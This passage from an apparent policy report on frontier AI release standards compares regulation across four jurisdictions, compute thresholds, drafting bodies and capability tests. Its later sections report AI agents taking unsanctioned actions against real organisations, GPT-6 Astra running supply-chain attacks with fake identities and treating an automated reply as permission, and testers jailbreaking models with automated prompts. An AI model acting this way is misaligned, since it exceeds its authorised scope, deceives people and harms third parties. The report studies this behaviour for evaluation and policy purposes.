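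AISI has done useful work by agreement with developers. It and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and in 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. It has also hired technical experts from leading developers. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code held AISI up as an example for the AI Office, remarking that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The EU has stronger legal powers, but the UK built up its technical team faster.

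Relying on consent lets developers decide when to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not given AISI access to models before release, months after they had agreed in principle to government testing. In 2025, Google DeepMind told *Time* that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the model was public. Neither company policy nor British law would have stopped the release if AISI had found a serious problem. Access could shrink if the secret US framework of 2026 restricts what American developers share with foreign governments.

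Some British regulators can act under other laws. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces duties on illegal content under the Online Safety Act and, in serious cases, can ask a court to restrict access to a service. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. Both powers depend on a particular breach, usually after a service is running, and neither is a test of whether a model is too dangerous to release.

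### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users, and large ones must appoint a local representative. Like the EU's law, it has one set of duties for AI in sensitive uses ("high-impact" AI) and another for the largest models.

Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A decree limits these duties to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The ministry indicated around the time the law took effect that no existing model met all these conditions. The duties are therefore hard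 to judge, because they may not have applied to anyone at first.

The Act doesn't require the ministry's approval before release, and it doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct the violation. An order to complete a missing risk assessment before sale might delay a release, but a developer that had assessed the risks properly could probably release the model even if the results were bad.

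South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an order. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Losing the goodwill of Korean officials would matter much more to a frontier developer than the money.

As in Europe, South Korea's privacy regulator has had more practical effect. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in the country after the regulator raised concerns about how the company handled personal data. The app returned about two months later.

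### The four systems compared

| Type of control | European Union | China | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | Summary of training data; summaries of safety reports where the Code requires them | Limited; test results go to officials | No general duty for frontier models | Limited; safety results go to the ministry |
| Notification with a waiting period | Notification, but no wait | The filing works as an approval | No | A report, but no wait |
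| Self-certification | Yes, for frontier models; for most high-risk systems from December 2027 | Providers assess themselves, but officials check | Only through companies' voluntary policies | Yes, for the largest models |
| Emergency stop | Yes, by the Commission, with large fines | Yes, by the CAC and other authorities | No general power | Orders to stop or correct a violation, with small fines |
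| Prior approval | Not for frontier models; outside certificates for some high-risk systems | In practice, for public services | No | No |

Suppose a developer wants to offer a hosted model that can take over a power-grid control network if someone removes its safeguards. In China, the model could meet every numerical threshold in the standard because none measures this ability, although officials might refuse the filing for other reasons. In the EU, the developer would have to test for the ability and justify the release, and the Commission could order the model off the market after release. In the UK, AISI might find the ability first if the developer invited it to test the model, but it could only advise. South Korea's ministry would receive the developer's own assessment if the model met the conditions for Article 32. The developer could lawfully launch in the EU, the UK or South Korea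 before any official had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

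## Drafting the standard

Whatever legal power a government relies on, the drafter must decide which models the standard covers, whether it demands a result or only a procedure, and who will update the technical details. A mistake can leave a dangerous model outside the standard or give a court a reason to strike part of it down.

### Estimating training computation

Laws and bills decide coverage by the computation used to train a model, by its measured abilities, by its developer's revenue, or by an agency's designation. Computation is the most common test because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple formula for large language models:

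C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, the model processes in training. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, roughly two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number of active parameters. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models, estimates the same total for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. That total is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a fifth of California's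 10^26. The developer would have to train the same 200-billion-parameter model on about 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

An inspector can check the figure by counting chips. If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed, they do 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 52 days.

Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. When a developer publishes too few details, Epoch AI, as an outsider, infers the computation from the model's benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. An error of that size could put the estimate for the example model at 8 × 10^24 or at 4 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on the developers'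 own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. A statute should at least require developers to keep their chip records and let officials inspect them.

### Why compute thresholds weaken

A small model trained on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, can stay below a compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computation used to generate private training data with the larger model counts towards the small model's total, but the computation used to train the larger model does not. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens for a new model with 20 billion parameters. Generating them takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model on them takes 6 × 10^23. The total is about a quarter of the EU's threshold, although the small model may gain many of the larger one's abilities.

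An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models, according to the National Law Review. Davis Wright Tremaine summarises the amended definition as depending only on training computation. A drafter could cover distilled models again by presuming that a model distilled from a covered model is also covered, unless tests show that it lacks the dangerous abilities. Counting the larger model's training computation would be less practical, because a company that distils a competitor's hosted model does not know how much computation was used to train it.

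Further training by another company creates a different gap. *California SB 53* (2025) counts a developer's own later training toward its compute threshold, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A company that downloads open weights and trains them to be better at hacking would usually have no duties under the law.

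In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, that is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or another 5 trillion tokens. Training it on 10 million tokens of hacking examples would take 500,000 times less computation than that. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reads the guidelines as leaving the significance of a change to case-by-case assessment. A company below one third is therefore not automatically exempt, but it has little reason to tell anyone about the change.

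A model can also do more if it gets more computation during use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or tries many times. A model that succeeds at an attack 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

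*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time computation. This would be hard to use as a legal threshold because users decide how much run-time computation to buy, often long after release. A simpler standard would keep the threshold on training computation and require testers to give the model a generous run-time budget. Ansari likewise regards training thresholds as useful for initial screening but not enough on their own.

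Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the EU's threshold and California's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to deal with many more models or raise their thresholds. But training methods keep improving, so a model just below a raised threshold may be more dangerous than one that was above the old threshold two years earlier.

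### Capability, revenue and designation

If coverage depends on measured ability, a short screening test can show a developer cheaply whether its model needs the full review.

The drafter must also choose between a fixed level of ability and a relative one. The EU's definition is relative, because it refers to the "most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise. A relative level suits a law meant to supervise whichever companies are leading, but it is less suitable for a release standard, because a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is just as dangerous after competitors release more capable ones.

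The Commission's guidelines handle safeguards better because they do not let a developer avoid the systemic-risk rules by arguing that its safeguards remove the risk. Coverage should depend on what a model can do without safeguards, since the review is meant to test whether the safeguards are good enough.

Revenue says little about danger, but it is easy to verify and helps a drafter decide how much reporting a company can afford.

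Designation lets an agency cover a model that the other tests miss. The EU Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must then wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, which would be much too long if the designation were holding up a release. In the United States, a developer cannot predict the result of the classified benchmark. An agency that designates models should have to give written reasons based on published criteria, and a developer should be able to appeal within days.

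These methods work better together than separately. A standard could cover:

- any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, counting later training by anyone
- any model distilled from a covered model
- any model that scores above a published level on a screening test
- any other model that the agency designates in writing

A model covered only because of its computation could be exempted from the standard if it scored low on the short screening test. This definition would at first cover many harmless models, but each would need only that test.

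SB 53 includes useful criteria for revising such definitions. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, considering among other things whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. With a compute threshold, developers can readily tell in advance whether they will be covered, but outsiders would struggle to verify it.

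### What counts as a new release

A developer may change a hosted model every few weeks, so fully reviewing every change would be impractical. But if the law never treats an update as a new release, a developer could get a weak model approved and then make it more capable without another review.

The EU treats a model as the same model throughout its life, even if its provider trains it further, so an update doesn't restart the process. The provider must still keep assessing the risks. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides which changes qualify.

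The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that would create emergency orders, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that requires a new risk assessment. Its examples are allowing users to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. Read literally, the definition could miss further training that makes a model much better at hacking but doesn't change how customers use it. The definition is also circular, since a change counts only if it requires an assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

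A drafter could instead require a new review when any of these things happens:

- the developer removes or weakens a safeguard
- the model gets tools that let it act on other computer systems
- the developer publishes the weights
- the model's score on the screening test rises by a stated amount
- training since the last full review exceeds a stated share of the original computation

The share should be cumulative. If it were one third, four updates of 10 per cent each would together trigger a review, although none would alone.

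A limited preview should count as a release when outsiders use the model for their own work. The FRONTIER Act copies SB 53's exclusion for evaluators. Laboratories need this exclusion to test a model before release, but a developer might describe 10,000 early customers as evaluators. The drafter can prevent this by limiting the exclusion to named testers who have a written test plan and do not use the model in their own products or operations.

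Offering a free preview in the EU can count as placing a model on the market if the developer does so as part of its business. Offering a preview only to American partners would not count, unless one of them built the model into a product for the EU and the developer had not clearly ruled that out.

Internal use needs its own trigger, because a company may never release the model to anyone outside. California and New York both require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use every three months. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, whereas New York requires the state to agree to the change. A stricter rule could require a review before a developer lets a model change the company's code or start training runs without a person's approval. That would cover the most worrying uses without requiring a review every time an engineer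 tries a new version.

### Performance, process and design standards

A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve. A process standard sets steps that the developer must follow, and a design standard lists features that the product must have. A drafter who wants to stop people from using a hosted model to break into computer networks could write any of them:

| Form | Possible wording |
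|---|---|
| Performance | With its safeguards on, the model may complete no more than 1 in 100 attempts at a listed set of network attacks, run by an approved laboratory with stated tools and time limits |
| Process | Before release, an outside team must spend at least 300 hours trying to get past the safeguards; the developer must fix every method that works, and a named executive must sign the record |
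| Design | The service must screen every prompt and answer with a separate filter, allow advanced security work only from verified accounts, and keep logs for 90 days |

The performance version lets the developer choose its own safeguards, including ones invented after the standard is written. But it is only as good as its test, and a developer may train its model to refuse the listed attacks while similar ones still work.

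An inspector can check the process version without a reliable test of the model, which is probably why most AI rules so far take this form, including SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. But a developer can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. For example, a serious jailbreak might take longer than the 300 hours to find.

The design version is the easiest to inspect but goes out of date fastest. If attackers learn to get past separate filters, the developer must keep paying for a filter that no longer works. The design version is also almost useless for models with open weights, because anyone can run them without the filter.

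Companies may argue in court about which kind of standard they face. In *Contini by Contini v. Hyundai Motor Co* (1995), a federal case in New York, Hyundai argued that a seat-belt rule was a design standard, so the belt's performance in the accident was irrelevant to whether it complied. An AI developer whose filter failed could make the same argument about the design version above. The drafter can prevent this by stating that a model with the required features must still pass the performance test.

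For now, the best choice is probably a process standard for most risks, with performance limits where different laboratories get the same result from the same test. Requiring a numerical result for a risk that no one can yet measure would make the standard look stricter without making the model safer, and a court might strike the requirement down.

### The airbag case

In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a case on early airbag rules, the Sixth Circuit struck down the standard's paragraph on the crash dummy and left the rest in force. But it also told the agency to postpone the automatic-protection requirement, the standard's main duty, until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a better dummy.

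In June 1976, almost seven years after the agency's first notice on airbags, a fully automatic system was still only one of three ways to comply (Department of Transportation, 1976). The department was planning another hearing.

The court interpreted the statute's phrase "objective terms" strictly. A test had to be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated", and compliance had to depend on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion. The dummy failed these requirements because its specification allowed a stiff or flexible neck, as well as differences in the chest and head that would change the measured forces. Two laboratories could therefore follow the rules and get different results from the same car.

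The court rejected the manufacturers' argument that the agency could require only technology that already existed. It held that the agency could make companies develop new safety devices, but could not make them invent the test as well. Under a similar AI statute, an agency could demand safeguards better than any now available, but it would first have to supply a repeatable way to measure them.

Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought the objectivity requirement applied to the limits on injury, not to the equipment for checking them, and that the agency could require manufacturers to help improve the dummy. His approach would be more convenient for AI, where developers often know best how to test their own models. But the majority had a good answer, which is that an injury limit means little to a manufacturer that cannot predict what the government's dummy will measure.

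*Chrysler* interprets a car statute, so it does not directly bind an agency that regulates AI. Congress could, and probably should, word an AI statute differently, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The statute could define a test as objective if two competent laboratories using it reach the same decision on the same model at least 95 per cent of the time. Before adopting a test, the agency would have to show that it meets this threshold by having several laboratories run it on several models. Under this definition, a test could use human graders as long as they agreed often enough.

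### Who writes standards, and how long they take

Drafting has to keep pace with new models. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, and by 11 September, 11 weeks later, an EU agency was testing the company's GPT-6 Astra. The last column of the table shows how many models a developer would produce, at one every 11 weeks, while each group was drafting.

| Drafting process | Who takes part | Time | Models at one every 11 weeks |
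|---|---|---|---|
| EU Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | Officials, with a one-month public consultation and expert advice | 12 weeks from the start of the consultation | 1 |
| White House Accord's minimum internal standards | Six companies and federal officials | 4 months, if they meet the January deadline | 2 |
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs; nearly 1,000 participants | 9 months | 4 |
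| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST staff, with workshops and public comments | 18 months | 7 |
| US airbag rule | The agency; more than 120 commenters | 20 months from first notice to the 1971 final rule | 8 |
| A typical ISO standard | Experts from national standards bodies | About 3 years | 14 |
| European standards for high-risk AI | Experts from national standards bodies | 3½ years, if they met their target of late 2026 | 17 |

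These documents differ a lot in length and legal force, so the table is only a rough guide. The guidelines were quick to draft partly because they interpret an existing law.

NIST can publish a draft without anyone's permission, then ask for comments and revise it. CAISI adds practical experience with unreleased models. Their guidance is voluntary, so companies have less reason to fight over the wording than over that of a rule with fines.

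A US agency must normally use notice-and-comment rulemaking to write a binding rule. It publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, responds to the important ones and publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Developers can then challenge the rule in court. The airbag rule had gone through 24 notices by the time the Sixth Circuit ruled on it, although manufacturers had asked for many of the changes. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, outside evaluators and model changes. The department could meet that deadline with short rules, but a rule with detailed tests would probably take longer. An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts interpret that exception narrowly.

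Drafting of the EU Code began with a meeting in September 2024, went through three published drafts and ended in July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. Independent experts wrote the text, while companies, academics and campaigners commented. The chairs also held separate workshops with the leading developers, which some campaign groups criticised as privileged access. The process took nine months, which is fast for a document this detailed. It was fast partly because the chairs could settle disagreements without putting each clause to a vote.

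The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been much slower. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, but their joint committee, JTC 21, missed that date. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including small drafting groups and permission to skip a final vote, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The finished standards will not set tests for frontier models, because the request covered high-risk systems.

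The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also work through national delegations that seek consensus. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023), is a process standard for managing AI within an organisation and sets no limit on what a model may do. International standards help companies that sell in many countries, but the slow procedure for writing them suits stable subjects, such as terminology and record-keeping, better than a list of current hacking tests.

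Industry can draft a standard fastest because the people who built the models also write the rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the White House Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. But companies have an interest in writing a standard that their next model will pass.

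### Who should write the standard

No single group has all the knowledge, independence, speed and legal authority needed to draft the standard, so it makes sense to divide the work. The legislature should name the harms and say who decides. An agency should set the binding limits through notice and comment, because those limits determine which products companies can sell. NIST and CAISI could write the test procedures in a separate document and revise them several times a year.

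Developers should supply data and criticise drafts but should not have a vote. They will reasonably object that officials may write tests that do not work. The best protection is to try each test on existing models before it becomes binding and to publish the results, except for details that would help attackers.

Separating the tests from the limits does not remove every delay. If models that passed the old test would fail a revised one, a court might treat the revision as a new rule that needs its own notice and comment. The statute could reduce this risk by authorising updates with a 14-day comment period, and by keeping the previous test in force if a court rejects the new one.

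One drawback of NIST's role is that developers, who now share unreleased models with CAISI by agreement, may be less open if CAISI's tests can keep a product off the market. A statute requiring access would solve part of the problem, but it would not make a company's engineers volunteer what they know. Having a different agency make the release decision might help preserve that cooperation.

### Making a private standard binding

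A 1995 US statute directs agencies to use private standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. Agencies usually do this through incorporation by reference, in which a regulation names a particular standard and makes it binding.

The airbag agency took the specification for its dummy from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Two months after the agency published its final rule in March 1971, the society's own subcommittee concluded that the document could serve only "as a guide rather than as a rigid set of specifications". The society had written it in general terms for researchers, and it was too loose for a rule with penalties. Much current guidance on testing AI models is also general, because its writers want to leave evaluators room for judgement. An agency that adopts such guidance must first replace words like "appropriate" and "sufficient"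 with criteria that a laboratory can measure.

A legislature also cannot hand its power to a private group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours that bound their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a system in which a private company helped calculate telephone charges, because the federal agency kept the final decision. A law requiring developers to follow "the current standard of the Frontier Model Forum", a group that leading developers founded, would too closely resemble the law in *Carter Coal*. The agency should examine the group's standard, take comments and adopt a dated version. If the group later changes its document, the old version stays binding until the agency adopts the new one, so the agency gives up some of the speed of industry drafting.

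Companies can also use private drafting to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private electrical code that many governments adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its meeting, and won the vote 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this conduct was not immune from antitrust law. Developers of hosted models could similarly try to write a standard that only hosted models can meet, such as one that requires logs of every prompt. An agency may have good safety reasons for treating open weights more strictly, but it should establish those reasons itself rather than accept them from the companies that would gain.

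The public must also be able to read a binding standard. Standards bodies often sell their documents and claim copyright in them. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that it was fair use for a non-profit group to post standards that had become part of US regulations. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, which form part of EU law. A government that pays for the drafting can avoid such disputes by requiring free publication from the start.

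## Choosing what to test and setting the pass mark

A standard that limits what a model can do needs a test for each dangerous ability and a score at which officials act. No laboratory can measure directly whether a model will cause an epidemic or a blackout. A drafter therefore has to name the harm, describe how a model could contribute to it, choose a measurable proxy for that contribution, and decide what score is too high.

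### From a harm to a pass mark

The table follows two harms through these steps, with invented pass marks.

| Step | Biology | Cyber | What the drafter has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Someone releases a virus that kills thousands of people | An attack on a grid operator blacks out a region for a week | Which harms justify holding back a model |
| Model's contribution | It coaches a person with no laboratory training | It carries out the break-in, so the attacker needs no skill | Who the likely attackers are, and what stops them now |
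| Measurable stand-in | Novices try to produce a harmless virus, with and without the model | The model attacks a simulated company network | How closely the stand-in resembles the real task |
| Pass mark | The model no more than doubles the novices' success rate | A successful break-in costs at least $10,000 in computation | How much extra risk the public should accept |

Suppose officials estimate that 200 people a year will seriously try to make a dangerous virus, that 1 in 1,000 will succeed without AI, and that each success will kill 10,000 people on average. The expected toll is 200 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 2,000 deaths a year, and a model that doubled the success rate would add 2,000 more. If only two people a year try, the same model would add 20. Laboratory tests can't measure how many people will try or how many each success will kill, so the pass mark depends partly on guesses about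 rare events.

The tolerable increase may also be too small to measure. If the public would accept no more than 100 extra deaths a year under the higher estimate, the model could raise the success rate by only 5 per cent. A trial would need tens of thousands of novices to detect so small an increase. The drafter would have to accept a looser pass mark or rely on less direct evidence.

For the network attack, cost is a better measure than the success rate because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt costs $100 and three in ten succeed, a successful break-in costs about $333 on average ($100 ÷ 0.3). The $10,000 mark is based on the assumption that a criminal could hire a skilled person for about that much, so a model that costs more per break-in would save no money. The mark is stricter than it looks because it leaves out the chance that a real company would notice a failed attempt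 and shut the attacker out.

### What each kind of test measures

The quickest tests to run are banks of questions, which makes them good for screening. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent on the test. AISI reports that models now also outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at troubleshooting laboratory work. But a high score doesn't show that a model would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or may follow good advice badly.

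An uplift study measures whether the model's knowledge helps such a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and split them at random into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters off.

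The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus often used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

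The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others. More people in the model group than in the other group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that using a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

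These results would not show whether the models met a pass mark. The estimate of 1.4 is below the hypothetical limit of a doubling, but the top of the range is above it. The study was designed on the expectation that 19 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would finish, and too few did to give a more precise estimate. The study was also slow compared with model development. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so their tools changed before they finished. An uplift study is the best evidence about novices, but a developer cannot run a new one for every release.

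Testing a model on long tasks in simulated networks is faster, and it suits cyber risks because the model can do the whole job itself. AISI's exercise "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with some access and has to steal passwords, move from one computer to another and copy data from a protected database. The exercise has 32 steps, which testers group into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

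*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22. A few months later, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

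A drafter who had counted only completed attacks would have seen a score of zero until the spring of 2026 and then a jump to 60 per cent. Counting steps would have given more than a year's warning. A good rule could use both measures, with the number of steps triggering closer review and the number of completed attacks determining whether the model passes. It would also have to set a token limit for the test, since raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent.

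All these tests measure what a model can do when asked, but others measure what it tends to do unasked. Tests of the second kind became urgent after an accident at AISI in the summer of 2026. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI recorded.

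*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer way to look for this behaviour. Another AI model invents the response to every command the tested model issues, so nothing reaches a real computer. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each about five times, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. In a typical scenario, the tested model has a difficult hacking exercise to solve, earlier attempts have failed, and someone appears to have left the internet connected by accident. The instructions list the networks the model may attack. The researchers then check whether it tries a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people use.

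GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage of its attack, trying to get malicious code into an outside project, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did, although it faced fewer scenarios (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra often created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, it asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of runs. It received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44 per cent of runs.

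The researchers deliberately wrote scenarios likely to provoke this behaviour, so 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often Astra would do it in ordinary use. The rate also depends on the scenarios' wording. In the ten most provocative scenarios, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that an earlier version of the test produced attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. The comparison between models is more informative than any single rate, although Souly and colleagues warn that Astra's suspicion that the scenarios were simulated may explain part of the increase.

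In OpenAI's own tests, the two newer models ranked the other way round. OpenAI described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Gooding reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of runs of one OpenAI test, while Astra never did. Both results can be true, because the scenarios differ. But if a standard required only that a model stay within its authorised scope, a developer could submit results from whichever test its model passed. The standard has to specify the test, and the laboratory should keep some of the scenarios secret so that developers cannot train for them.

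Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get a model to do something its safeguards forbid. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how an AISI team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one unnamed system until it explained how to make a lethal mixture. The team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Hours of expert effort are a natural unit for a pass mark, but drafters should use them carefully, because once someone publishes a working jailbreak, the next person may need only a few minutes.

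### How quickly tests stop discriminating

A test stops discriminating when every leading model gets nearly full marks. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how fast this can happen. It measures general problem-solving and not danger. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its makers reported that people could solve every game. Leading models scored below 1 per cent when it launched in March. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the later scores:

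| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Some of the rise came from a change in the test software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent with standard software, which lets a model keep only its own notes between moves, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had already objected to the July result, saying GPT-5.6 could beat Opus 5 with a newer interface and two extra settings. A pass mark of 50 per cent would have looked hard to reach in early July, but GPT-6 exceeded it eight weeks later with either kind of software.

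Safety tests have become outdated just as quickly. Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking exercises, even on a small budget. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

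A saturated test can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, so officials can keep using it with a fixed pass mark. But to decide how strong the safeguards must be, they also need to know how much more dangerous the next model is, which a saturated test cannot measure.

An agency has to finish a harder test before models start to make progress on the current one. If it had waited to start replacing ARC-AGI-3 until a model first scored above, say, 10 per cent, it would have had 40 days before a model reached nearly full marks. That is about a quarter of the time AISI needed to build Zero Energy.

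### Absolute marks, relative marks and marks tied to safeguards

An absolute pass mark stays the same whatever other models can do. It is easy to explain and treats every developer alike, but a developer can object that holding back its model achieves nothing if a rival already sells one with the same ability. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026 when the government restricted Fable.

A relative mark is based on that argument and requires only that a new model be no more dangerous than those already available. Its weakness is that small increases add up. If each new model may be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the tenth new model could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. Even if the rule allowed no increase, one dangerous model approved by mistake would become the baseline for all later ones.

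The baseline matters more than the size of the allowed increase. A hosted model is a poor baseline because its developer can still withdraw it, whereas open weights remain available for good. AISI found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A baseline of open models would therefore be stricter than one that also included closed models, but it would still loosen as new open models came out. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework avoided this for biological weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, a fixed date that makes a relative pass mark work much like an absolute one.

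A third approach ties the pass mark to safeguards. A model that scores high on capability needs stronger safeguards, and the developer may release it only if those safeguards pass their own test. OpenAI follows this approach with Astra and requires the stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

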